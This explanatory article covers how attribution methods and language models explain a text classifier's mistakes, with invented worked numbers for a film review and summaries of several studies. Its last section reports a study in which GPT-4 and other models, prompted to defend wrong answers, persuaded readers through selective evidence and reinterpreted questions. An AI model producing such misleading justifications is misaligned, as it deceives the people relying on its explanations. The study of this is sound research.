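# Using language models to explain why a text classifier got an input wrong

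## What does it mean to explain a classifier's mistake?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label from a fixed list to a piece of text. Online shops use classifiers to file products under the right heading, support desks use them to route messages, and researchers use them to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learned the task from labelled texts, and an observer cannot tell from their internal arithmetic why a text received a particular label. This is a problem when the label is wrong and somebody has to find out why. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write a fluent account of almost any text, so an obvious approach is to show it the text, the wrong label and the right one, and ask it to explain the mistake.

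The classifier is the model whose prediction needs explaining, and the explainer is the language model that writes the explanation. They are different models unless a study uses one model for both.

The question "Why was this wrong?" has at least three meanings, and a language model can answer one of them without any information about the classifier.

### From text to label

A neural classifier splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes one score for each label and predicts the label with the highest score (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, *More Than Words*, 2021). If the predicted label differs from the true label, the text is a misclassified input.

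With two labels, only the difference between the scores matters. Let d be the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative". In the usual set-up d is the log-odds of "positive", and the probability follows from it:

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A value of 0 means an even split, and anything above 0 makes the prediction "positive".

The margin is the classifier's score for the predicted label minus its score for the true label. For a correct prediction the two labels are the same and the margin is zero. For a misclassified input it is above zero, and it measures how far the true label fell short. (With three or more labels there is a small complication: lowering the predicted label's score by the full margin may simply put some third label on top.)

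An example will help, and the same one will serve throughout. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025), in *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, discuss this made-up film review:

> Would never watch again. Absolutely terrible overall. The ending was decent.

Their classifier was a version of DistilBERT, a small neural language model, tuned on short phrases from film reviews. It correctly labelled about 89% of 50,000 longer reviews from IMDB but tended to mistake very short negative reviews for positive ones. They report that for this review, the classifier gave "decent" more weight than all the negative phrases together. They do not print the individual weights, so the numbers below are invented and simple enough to check by hand.

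| Part of the review | Invented contribution to the log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "decent" | +3.0 |
| "never watch again" | −1.1 |
| "absolutely terrible" | −1.4 |
| everything else | 0 |
| Total | +0.5 |

A total of +0.5 gives a probability of 0.62 for "positive". The true label is "negative", so the prediction is wrong by a margin of 0.5.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks why the classifier got this review wrong might want to know any of these things:

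- Why does the text deserve its true label?
- Why did the classifier give it a different one?
- What in the classifier's training made it do so?

We can first explain the true label. The reviewer found the film terrible and would never watch it again, and a decent ending does not make up for that. This is a good explanation, and anyone who reads English can write it without running the classifier or even knowing that there is one. Much of the field's data consists of such explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of explanations for language tasks, most of them written by people, and describe them as justifications for the true label. In one case, an annotator had to explain why a dog running on a track contradicts the claim that it is running around its yard. The annotator's explanation, that a race track is not usually in someone's yard,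 relies on knowledge of tracks and yards and not on information about a classifier.

Explaining what in a text points to its true label can help a classifier, even if the explanation doesn't identify what caused the mistake. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) collected training texts that a classifier had got wrong and asked a language model what in each text pointed to the true label rather than the predicted one. They condensed the answers into one rule for each pair of labels that the classifier kept confusing, and added the rules to the classifier's prompt. The classifier was itself a language model, Qwen3-32B, which also wrote the rules. On a shop catalogue with 351 product labels, the rules raised macro F1, an accuracy measure that counts every label equally, from 74.2 to 76.7 with the candidate labels held the same. But the procedure used the classifier's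 errors only to determine which pairs of labels needed a rule, and didn't look for what caused them. Rules from a larger model also helped several smaller ones, which suggests that the rules describe the catalogue rather than the faults of one particular classifier.

Why the classifier gave the other label is a separate question. In the invented example, "decent" added 3.0 to the score and the two condemnations subtracted only 2.5. Suppose a second classifier is the same except that it gives "decent" no weight and "overall" +3.0. Its total is also +0.5, so it predicts the same wrong label with the same probability, but because of a different word. An explainer that has only the text and the two labels cannot tell these classifiers apart. The same explanation of why the review is negative is correct for both, but a correct explanation of the mistake has to differ. To explain the mistake, the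 explainer needs information from the classifier, such as its word scores, its predictions on altered texts, or its internal workings.

An explanation can also trace a mistake to its cause in training. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give a clear example, though it concerns a classifier's general behaviour rather than a particular error. They trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It got 94% of unseen posts right, yet it relied on words like "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. This reliance came from the training data, where "Posting" occurred in 22% of the texts, and 99% of those were labelled "Atheism". The word was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in general.

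*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) also goes from the prediction back to the training data, this time to study an actual error by an image classifier, which mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Older explanation methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion", which would fit many bird photographs. The paper's own method produced "wetland habitat", which is a claim about the prediction. A separate look at the training data showed that most of the heron photographs included wetlands. It is a good inference, but still an inference, that the classifier made this mistake because of those photographs.

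Nobody has taken that step for the film review. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu hypothesize that one mildly positive word can tip a very short review toward a positive label, but they do not report how often "decent" appeared in positive phrases in the training data.

### When the label is the mistake

So far the classifier has been wrong. Sometimes the dataset is wrong instead, and a correct prediction looks like an error.

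Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets and had five paid workers check each case they reviewed. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it, and found 725 errors among the 25,000 IMDB test reviews (2.9%). A majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of these. The workers reached no majority on the other 552, so it is doubtful that those reviews have a true label to explain.

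A label error rate of 2.9% matters because the classifier's errors are rare too. A classifier with 89% accuracy has about 11 apparent errors per hundred reviews. If it disagreed with every one of those 725 labels, the label errors would make up roughly a quarter of its apparent errors. This is the upper limit, not an estimate, but anyone who collects misclassified inputs also collects label errors.

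*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring the overlap between models' apparent mistakes and label errors. Several language models, including GPT-4, judged whether one text was factually consistent with another, on samples of 160 examples from each of four datasets. Two experts then re-examined every example where the models disagreed with the dataset, without seeing the models' label or the dataset's. They found that the dataset's label was wrong in 6% to 21% of all examples, depending on the dataset. Dividing those figures by the rates of disagreement shows that label errors accounted for between about 28% and 62% of the models' apparent mistakes. These judgements were difficult, so film sentiment datasets should have fewer label errors.

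It can be hard to tell whether the classifier or the label is wrong. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu list an IMDB review that opens with "Masterpiece", gives a 10/10 rating and is labelled "negative". They take this for a label error, and it may well be one. The review may also be a joke, in which case the label is right and the classifier failed to detect the irony. Prompting the explainer to account for the classifier's error assumes in advance that the label is right.

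### Faithful and plausible explanations

If the label is right and the classifier is wrong, an explanation of the mistake can be good in two ways. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what caused the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the two should be kept separate. In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) treat an explanation as plausible if most people who see it agree that it explains the prediction well.

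An explanation of the film review's misclassification can be plausible, faithful or both. "The classifier took the last sentence as the reviewer's final verdict" sounds sensible, but it is false under the invented weights because a sentence's position doesn't affect the sum. "The word 'decent' outweighed two condemnations" is both plausible and faithful. For the second invented classifier, the faithful explanation is that "overall" pushed the review towards "positive", which sounds like nonsense.

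Jacovi and Goldberg discuss almost exactly this situation, in which a separate text generator learns to explain predictions from explanations that people wrote. They argue that its output will tend to be plausible, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful. Today's language models learn from far more than explanation datasets, but their fluency is still no evidence that they have access to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, for instance when a judge relies on it to decide how far to trust a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

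They also conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They add that a test of faithfulness should not use the true labels, because those reflect what the model should have done. An explanation method ought to work on wrong predictions just as it does on right ones. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to run the classifier again, for example by deleting the words that an explanation names and checking whether the prediction changes.

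An explanation can help people spot a classifier's mistakes without being faithful to how the classifier made its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the classifier when they saw highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are false explanations of its decisions. They conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees and that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable.

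### Attributions and counterfactual edits

A faithful account is usually based on an attribution, which gives each word a number that estimates how much the word pushed the classifier towards a label. Three methods for computing attributions are common.

**LIME**, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Each word's weight in that sum is its attribution. Because the copies are random, the attributions can change from one run to the next. If the classifier behaves irregularly even close to the original text, there may be no weighted sum that describes it well.

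*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced **SHAP**, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. SHAP starts from the classifier's average output, reveals the words one at a time and records how much each word changes the output. A word's effect can depend on which words were revealed before it, so SHAP averages the effect over all possible orders to get the word's attribution. The attributions and the starting value add up exactly to the classifier's output. The exact calculation has to consider every subset of the words, which is impractical at around 30 words, so in practice programs use a sample. For a purely additive classifier with independent features, each attribution is just the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average value. If "decent" occurred in one background text out of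 ten, its attribution would be 3.0 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.7.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces **integrated gradients**, a method that needs access to the network's internals. A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the input. The gradient at the text itself can mislead, because an output that has levelled off no longer responds to small changes in the word that raised it. The method therefore starts from an empty baseline (for text, a vector of zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input, and accumulates the gradients along the way to compute an attribution for each part of the input. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline.

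On the invented classifier, all three methods give the same three scores, +3.0, −1.1 and −1.4, provided that they explain the log-odds and use a text without the phrases in question as the baseline. Real networks are not additive, so the methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit, while averaging over orders gives each input half. They admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. A claim that the classifier relied on a word is therefore always relative to a method and a baseline.

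Another way to explain a mistake is with a counterfactual edit, a small change to the text that changes the classifier's prediction. Replacing "decent" with a word of zero weight lowers the total from +0.5 to −2.5 and the probability of "positive" to 0.08, so the classifier gets the review right. A method called MiCE automates the search for such edits. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), it uses gradients to find the most important words, masks them, has a second model fill the gaps, and repeats until the prediction changes. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) calls these edits "contrastive" instead, since they show why the classifier gave one label rather than another.

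How much an edit explains depends on how small it is. In a worked example from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), one language model both classifies and edits. It changes a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into one that was "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The label flips, but the edit replaces every complaint at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered. Different small edits can also correct the same prediction. If a second "absolutely terrible" counted for another −1.4, adding it to the earlier film review would bring the total to −0.9 and correct the prediction too, but the excessive weight on "decent" would remain.

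## Why do methods tested on correct predictions fall short on wrong ones?

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients perform the same calculations whether a prediction is right or wrong. Their shortcomings on wrong predictions come largely from how researchers have used and tested them. Most tests cover only correct predictions, and many give higher scores to attributions that match a person's reasons for the true label. When a prediction is wrong, someone must also choose whether the attribution should explain the predicted label or the true one.

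### Tests that reward the right answer

A common test compares the top words of an attribution with a rationale, a piece of the text that supports a particular label. Human annotators usually pick the rationales. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) gives "great movie" as an example of a rationale for "positive". That paper treats agreement with rationales as a measure of plausibility and measures faithfulness separately. So does *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), which examines language models that explain their own predictions.

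When a classifier correctly labels a review negative, it has often used the words a person would use, so an attribution's agreement with an annotator's rationale is at least a hint that the attribution is accurate. When the prediction is wrong, agreement can be a sign that the attribution is inaccurate. An annotator's rationale for the film review would contain "never watch again" and "absolutely terrible", but the invented classifier labelled the review positive because of "decent". A faithful attribution would get no credit for putting "decent" first, while one that put "absolutely terrible" first would get full credit, even though that phrase pushed the score 1.4 points away from the prediction.

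*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) gives the general reason. An explanation can differ from human reasons because it is poor, but also because the classifier is inaccurate or reasons differently from people.

Leaving errors out of a test can also make empty explanations look useful. If the classifier is more accurate than the people it advises, any explanation that persuades them to trust it will raise their accuracy, even an empty one. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) set out to avoid this problem in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. They argue that useful explanations have to help people overturn the classifier's mistakes more often than they lead people to reject its correct answers. A test can only show whether they do if it contains plenty of mistakes.

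One study chose 96 Wikipedia comments so that its classifier was right on only about half of them, judged by the existing labels. In the main experiment, 480 people guessed what share of other readers would find each comment toxic, choosing among four bands. They were right 54.4% of the time with no help, 52.5% when they saw the classifier's prediction, and 52.4% when the classifier's key words were highlighted as well. Seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy where the classifier was right and lowered it where the classifier was wrong, and the highlights did not significantly change this.

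The highlights did change which mistakes people made. When people saw no prediction from the classifier, highlighting raised the rate of missed toxic comments from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered the rate of false alarms from 17.9% to 13.3%. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and neglected the rest. Their classifier highlighted little or nothing in comments it judged harmless, so the highlights could do little to show a reader why it had missed an insult.

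### Which label to explain

Attribution software requires a setting for which label's score to divide up. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, a documentation page for a widely used attribution library, calls this setting the target. According to its documentation, a similar library from the software company Seldon accepts either true or predicted labels as targets. Both choices give the same result when the prediction is correct. When it is wrong, targeting the predicted label shows what raised the wrong label's score, while targeting the true label shows what raised the right label's score.

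Neither quite explains why the classifier chose one label rather than another. Explaining that requires a contrastive target for the attribution, the difference between the two labels' scores. For a misclassified input, that difference is the margin.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) develops such targets for models that predict the next word of a text. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution tends to give most of the credit to the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing" but not any particular one. If we ask why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" becomes important. If the alternative is "walking", the important word is "stop".

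The simplest version of their method deletes one word at a time. In the terms of a classifier, it computes

contribution of a word = (predicted label's score with the word − its score without the word) − (true label's score with the word − its score without the word)

Rearranging the terms gives the margin with the word minus the margin without it. The gradient versions do the same thing by subtracting one score from the other before taking the gradient.

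In the film review example, the earlier numbers were contributions to the log-odds, which are already a difference between two scores. The table below splits each number into its contributions to the two scores, again with invented values, and adds the word "ending", which raises both scores equally. All other words contribute nothing.

| Part of the review | Contribution to "positive" score | Contribution to "negative" score | Contribution to the margin |
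|---|---|---|---|
| "ending" | +3.5 | +3.5 | 0 |
| "decent" | +2.0 | −1.0 | +3.0 |
| "never watch again" | +0.4 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| "absolutely terrible" | −0.6 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Total | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

The top word is "ending" whether the target is "positive" or "negative", and with the "positive" target, "never watch again" appears as mild evidence for a good review. Only the contrastive target ranks "decent" first and gives "ending" a contribution of zero, and its contributions add up to the margin of 0.5.

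With two labels the problem often disappears, because many programs attribute the probability or the log-odds instead of a raw score. Whatever raises the probability of "positive" lowers that of "negative" by the same amount, so the attribution is already contrastive. With more than two labels, the problem returns. Suppose a classifier files a science story under business. The word "software" might raise the probability of both business and science while lowering that of sport. It would then count as evidence for "business" even though it doesn't help decide between business and science.

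There is only weak evidence that contrastive targets help readers understand errors. Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, using examples chosen so that GPT-2 was right half the time. Over all 4,000 answers, the students guessed significantly better with contrastive explanations than with ordinary ones. Where GPT-2 was wrong, however, they guessed correctly 48.25% of the time without an explanation and 52.25% with either type of contrastive explanation, both close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The study tested next-word prediction, and classification with a few labels may be easier to follow.

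### When crowd workers see only the top words

*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of attribution on misclassified texts. The researchers used BERT, a neural language model, to build two classifiers. One sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative, and the other sorted items from the AG News dataset into world, sports, business and science. The main experiment used 100 correctly classified texts from each dataset. According to the paper, earlier studies had also kept to correct predictions because attribution methods usually did poorly on errors. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 100 misclassified texts from each dataset.

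Seven attribution methods ranked the words of every text: integrated gradients, three other gradient-based methods, LIME, and two methods that use attention, the weights with which BERT combines information from different words. A random ranking served as a baseline. Eight hundred crowd workers saw only the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words, with dots in place of the rest, and had to name the label or answer "I don't know". Five workers judged each case, which counted as a success if the true label got more votes than any other answer.

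Integrated gradients did best overall on correct predictions. The table gives the number of successes out of 100 for that method and for random words.

| Words shown | IMDB, correct | IMDB, misclassified | AG News, correct | AG News, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, integrated gradients | 74 | 21 | 79 | 50 |
| 5, random | 25 | 19 | 46 | 15 |
| 40, integrated gradients | 87 | 30 | 80 | 26 |
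| 40, random | 54 | 38 | 73 | 24 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the classifier had failed to pick up the important words and that the methods had correctly shown this. They conclude that attribution is effective for misclassified texts too.

The scoring cannot support that conclusion. If a method shows workers the word "decent" from the film review, they will probably answer "positive". A faithful explanation of the error should lead them to that answer, yet it counts as a failure. If the method shows them "the" and "was", they will answer "I don't know", which also counts as a failure. So the 79 failures on IMDB could be cases where the method faithfully showed misleading words, cases where it showed noise, or any mixture of the two. Separating them would require counting how often workers named the predicted label. The released data cover individual cases, so somebody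 may be able to do this.

Part of the drop also occurred because the misclassified texts were harder to label from any selection of words. Lu and colleagues make this point, since random words did worse on them too. This explains much of the drop on AG News. With five words, integrated gradients beat random words by 33 cases on correct predictions (79 against 46) and by 35 on errors (50 against 15), so its advantage didn't shrink. With forty words, every method and the random baseline scored between 21 and 26 on the misclassified items, about what guessing among four labels would give. Forty words may be most of a short news item. If so, many of these items were ambiguous or had label errors, and no choice of words would have led people to the true label.

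On IMDB, by contrast, the advantage of integrated gradients with five words fell from 49 cases to 2, and with twenty or more words the method did worse than random. These results fit the paper's explanation better, because we would expect them if the method's top words pointed to the wrong label. But we would also expect them if the method simply worked badly on difficult reviews.

The choice of target might explain the contrast, but Lu and colleagues do not state which label the attributions were meant to explain. They note that five of their seven methods need a target, and report that they left all of Captum's settings at their defaults. That doesn't identify the label, because Captum requires the user to supply a target unless the classifier has a single output. If the target was the true label, the 50 successes on AG News are unsurprising, because the method was meant to find words that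 supported the answer the workers had to give. The successes are puzzling if the target was the predicted label. Lu and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may bring out important words that the classifier could have learned to use.

One comparison suggests that the true label may play a part. With five words shown on AG News, the better of the two attention methods, which need no target label, beat random words by 27 cases on correct predictions but by only 9 on wrong ones. The four gradient methods kept most of their advantage. However, the other attention method also kept most of its small advantage (10 cases, then 7), and with 100 texts per condition these differences are too small to settle the question.

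### Scoring people against the predicted label

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had already run an experiment with the opposite scoring rule. They trained neural classifiers on Amazon product reviews (positive or negative) and scientific abstracts (computer science, mathematics or physics). Then they compared nine ways of selecting important words or phrases, including two random ones. Each of their three tasks used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified.

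The task closest to the Lu experiment used only predictions the classifier made with more than 90% confidence. Participants saw up to three pieces of evidence, without the rest of the text, and guessed the label. A guess counted as correct if it matched the *predicted* label, even when that label was wrong. Scores ran from −1 for a confident incorrect guess to 1 for a confident correct one.

LIME's evidence pointed to the classifier's label nearly as well on errors as on correct predictions. It scored 0.74 on correctly classified Amazon reviews and 0.64 on misclassified ones, and 0.75 and 0.64 on scientific abstracts. Other methods did much worse. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, dropped from 0.26 to about zero on Amazon when it selected single words. DeepLIFT, a related method that measures differences from a baseline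 input, dropped from 0.37 to 0.04. The scoring rule does not explain these drops, so these methods do fall short on errors.

In the Lu experiment, LIME came last among the seven methods, below randomly chosen words, even on correct predictions. The classifiers and settings differed between the tests, so the scoring rule is not the only possible cause. Still, a method's rank in one test is a poor guide to its rank in another.

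A high score on this task shows only that the selected words suggest the predicted label to a person. Anyone who knows that label could pick such words, so the score does not establish faithfulness either.

For their task on uncertain predictions, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used texts on which the classifier was less than 70% confident, a range that includes the film review at 62%. Participants saw the predicted label, the probabilities, and the top evidence for and against the prediction, and had to name the true label. On misclassified texts, every method got a negative score, from −0.25 to −0.55, so people mostly accepted the classifier's wrong label. Random phrases scored best on misclassified abstracts.

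The evidence did help in some cases. The classifier had labelled one computer science abstract as physics, and the evidence for "physics" included "derive policy gradients" and "armed bandit settings with". A participant recognised these as computer science phrases, saw that they were poor evidence for physics, and confidently gave the right answer.

In the remaining task, people judged which of two classifiers was more reasonable, one of them deliberately made worse. On the scientific abstracts, phrases from relevance propagation and DeepLIFT helped somewhat when both classifiers were right, but no method clearly stood out when both were wrong.

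*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) tested whether attributions help people understand an image classifier's errors. Crowd workers saw a picture and its true label, and were told that a computer had mislabeled it. They then guessed which label the computer had given, choosing from the actual wrong label and four random ones. Some workers also saw five saliency maps, which mark the regions of the picture most important to the classifier.

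The maps made people worse at guessing. In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with the maps and 81% without. In the second, which used the same 200 pictures in both conditions but different workers, the figures were 63% and 73%. The maps reduced accuracy most on two kinds of classifier error. Accuracy fell from 84% to 66% when the classifier had confused things that look alike, and from 59% to 41% when it had relied on a misleading background, for example by predicting "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one. The second kind of error comes from a shortcut, which an explanation should ideally reveal.

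Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may not be accurate enough, that a heat map may be a poor way to convey the information, or that the methods may work badly when the classifier is wrong. They also showed all the maps on one page, so the other maps could have made a good one less helpful. It is unknown whether the result holds for text.

The workers without maps knew nothing about the classifier, yet they guessed its mistake in 73% to 81% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. Many errors are therefore easy to guess from the input and the true label, at least when the alternatives are random. A language model that gives a sensible account of a mistake may be relying only on the same information.

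### A method built for errors

*X-MAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an attribution resembles those the same classifier produces on inputs it classifies correctly, rather than whether it agrees with a person's reasons. The paper applies this comparison to spam and phishing, with three simple classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes.

X-MAP first computes SHAP values for the features of each message, which are mostly words and short phrases. It separates the values that support "spam" from those that support "legitimate" and keeps the 200 highest-ranked features on each side. It then uses non-negative matrix factorization to group features that tend to contribute together into ten topics per side. For example, words about prizes might form one topic and words about bank accounts another. Finally, X-MAP adds up a message's SHAP values within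 each topic and divides by the total to get the share of the evidence that came from each topic.

X-MAP then averages these shares over the messages that the classifier correctly classified as spam, which gives a profile of a normal spam prediction. It builds a separate profile from correctly classified legitimate messages. X-MAP compares each new message with the profile for its *predicted* label, so it doesn't need the message's true label.

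The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of shares are. If p is the message, q is the profile and m is the average of the two, then

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

where the sums run over the topics. Identical shares give 0. Take an invented case with two topics and a profile of 80% and 20%. With logarithms to base 2, a message at 70% and 30% has a divergence of about 0.01, and a message with the shares reversed, at 20% and 80%, has one of 0.28.

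On a collection of text messages, the logistic regression classifier's correct spam predictions diverged from the spam profile by 0.205 on average, compared with 0.549 for legitimate messages it wrongly called spam. The other two classifiers showed a similar gap. The gap was smaller for messages classified as legitimate, with divergence averaging 0.054 for correct predictions and 0.121 for missed spam. Zhang and colleagues note that missed spam often lacks strong, coherent signs of spam, so the topics capture less.

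A score can differ on average between errors and correct predictions and still be poor at detecting errors. The obvious alternative is an uncertainty score, which uses only the classifier's output probabilities and flags predictions where the classifier was nearly undecided. The table compares this score with X-MAP on the text messages by AUROC, the chance that a random error gets a higher score than a random correct prediction. The X-MAP column takes the best of eight variants in each row, which biases the comparison in X-MAP's favor.

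| Classifier | Predicted label | X-MAP, best variant | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | spam | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | legitimate | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Support vector machine | spam | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Support vector machine | legitimate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Naive Bayes | spam | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Naive Bayes | legitimate | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The plain uncertainty score does better than X-MAP in five of the six rows. The exception is logistic regression's spam predictions, where the difference is large in practice. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the errors among those predictions, X-MAP wrongly flagged 9% of the correct ones, compared with 63% for the uncertainty score.

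Zhang and colleagues also used X-MAP to recheck predictions that an uncertainty score had rejected. For logistic regression, it restored 94% of the correct predictions and 15% of the errors. For naive Bayes, it restored a similar share of the correct predictions but 76% of the errors.

The case for X-MAP thus rests mostly on its explanations, since an uncertainty score includes no reasons. X-MAP can show which topics supplied an unusual share of the evidence for a prediction. Unusual evidence is not always wrong, though, and the paper leaves for future work the question of whether the topics help security analysts. An analyst gets a set of weighted word groups, and somebody still has to turn them into a sentence about why the classifier got the message wrong.

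## What can a language model explain from the text, the labels and attribution scores?

X-MAP produces weighted groups of words, and LIME and SHAP produce a column of numbers. A language model can put this output into sentences, or it can explain the mistake without any numbers. The prompt determines how much information the model has about the mistake. It must include at least the text and the predicted label. Someone who already knows that the prediction is wrong can add the true label, and attribution scores can also be included. A language model given only this material cannot run the classifier, so it cannot test a guess, for example by deleting "decent" from the film review and checking the new prediction.

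### The text and the labels alone

An explainer given only the film review and its two labels would presumably name "decent" as the cause of the mistake. That explanation is right for the first invented classifier but wrong for the second, which relied on "overall".

A more capable language model would do no better, because the missing information isn't in the text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of explanation methods, calls the general problem non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well. Its argument covers methods that can use a network's responses to many inputs, and a language model given one text and one prediction has far less evidence.

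*Balanced and Explainable Social Media Analysis for Public Health with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes ALEX, a system that gives a language model roughly this task. They built it for a 2023 competition on health-related social media posts. A neural classifier from the BERT family first labels each post. GPT-3.5 then receives the post, the predicted label, the competition's labelling rules and a few worked examples. It must answer "True" or "False" and give its reasons in at most 30 words. It does not see the true label, so it must find the mistakes as well as explain them.

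In one worked example, the post "I've had SAD" (social anxiety disorder) has the label 0, meaning no diagnosis. The right answer is "False", because the user plainly says he has the disorder. After a "False", ALEX switches to the other label or, in the task with three labels, to the most common one.

The table gives accuracy in percent with and without these corrections.

| Task | Posts | No check | GPT-3.5 checks one predicted label | GPT-3.5 checks every prediction |
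|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID diagnosis | 400 | 96.7 | 95.1 | 89.3 |
| Opinion of a therapy | 753 | 74.3 | 77.8 | 71.9 |
| Social anxiety diagnosis | 680 | 87.9 | 89.8 | 81.3 |

Checking every prediction made the results worse in all three tasks. In the two diagnosis tasks, GPT-3.5 tended to call posts positive regardless of the facts, although the prompt told it to answer "True" in most uncertain cases. Jiang and colleagues therefore had it check only one predicted label per task. This produced a net gain of about 26 correct posts in the therapy task and 13 in the anxiety task. In the COVID task, where the classifier was already right nearly 97% of the time, it produced a net loss of about 6, and they left the check out of that task. All these figures come from the validation posts on which they compared the variants, so they may slightly overstate the gains.

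Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. For a post whose author reported a COVID diagnosis, GPT-3.5 wrote that the label should be 1 and that it was 1, but then wrote that "1=1 is False".

Jiang and colleagues scored the corrected labels but not the explanations. Even a good explanation from ALEX only shows why a post deserves its true label. The user's reported diagnosis, for example, doesn't explain why BERT predicted 0. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test GPT-3.5 as a classifier on its own, so it is unclear whether seeing BERT's label helped it.

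### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

In ALEX, GPT-3.5 could reject the label. A prompt can instead ask for reasons why the label is correct. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) studied how persuasive such reasons are when the answer is wrong.

The researchers chose the wrong answers themselves instead of using a classifier's mistakes. For 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, they picked an answer they considered only slightly worse than the right one. For 600 sentence pairs in which the first sentence either implies or contradicts the second, they used "neutral" as the wrong label. They gave the explainer the question, the options and the wrong answer, and prompted it to convince an audience that this answer was "definitely correct". For the everyday questions, they also told it not to acknowledge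 that the other options were possible.

Three crowd workers then rated how convincing the wrong answer to each everyday question was, before and after reading the explanation. They could choose 1, 3 or 5.

| Explainer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but all except GPT-4's are small. It is also hard to know what the ratings measure. The "before" ratings are for answers without an explanation, so they should be about the same in every row, but they differ by up to 0.78, more than any of the three increases. Ajwani and colleagues report poor agreement between the workers. They did not include an uninformative explanation for comparison, so part of the increase may come from asking people the same thing twice.

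Workers rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, so false statements can't account for much of their persuasiveness. Another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, searched the explanations for ten persuasion strategies. It found selective evidence in 79% of GPT-4's explanations for the everyday questions, and reinterpretation of the question in over 90% of the explanations for the sentence pairs. In one pair, the first sentence describes two boys throwing pebbles into water, and the second repeats this with fewer details. To defend the label "neutral", GPT-4 argued that the shorter sentence was accurate but not comprehensive. That is true, but "neutral" means that the first sentence leaves open whether the second is correct.

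An explainer could easily do the same with the film review. It could write that the reviewer closes with a kind word about the ending, which is true but only a guess at why the classifier made its mistake. A person who knows the true label probably won't believe the wrong one, but may well take the guess for the classifier's actual reason.

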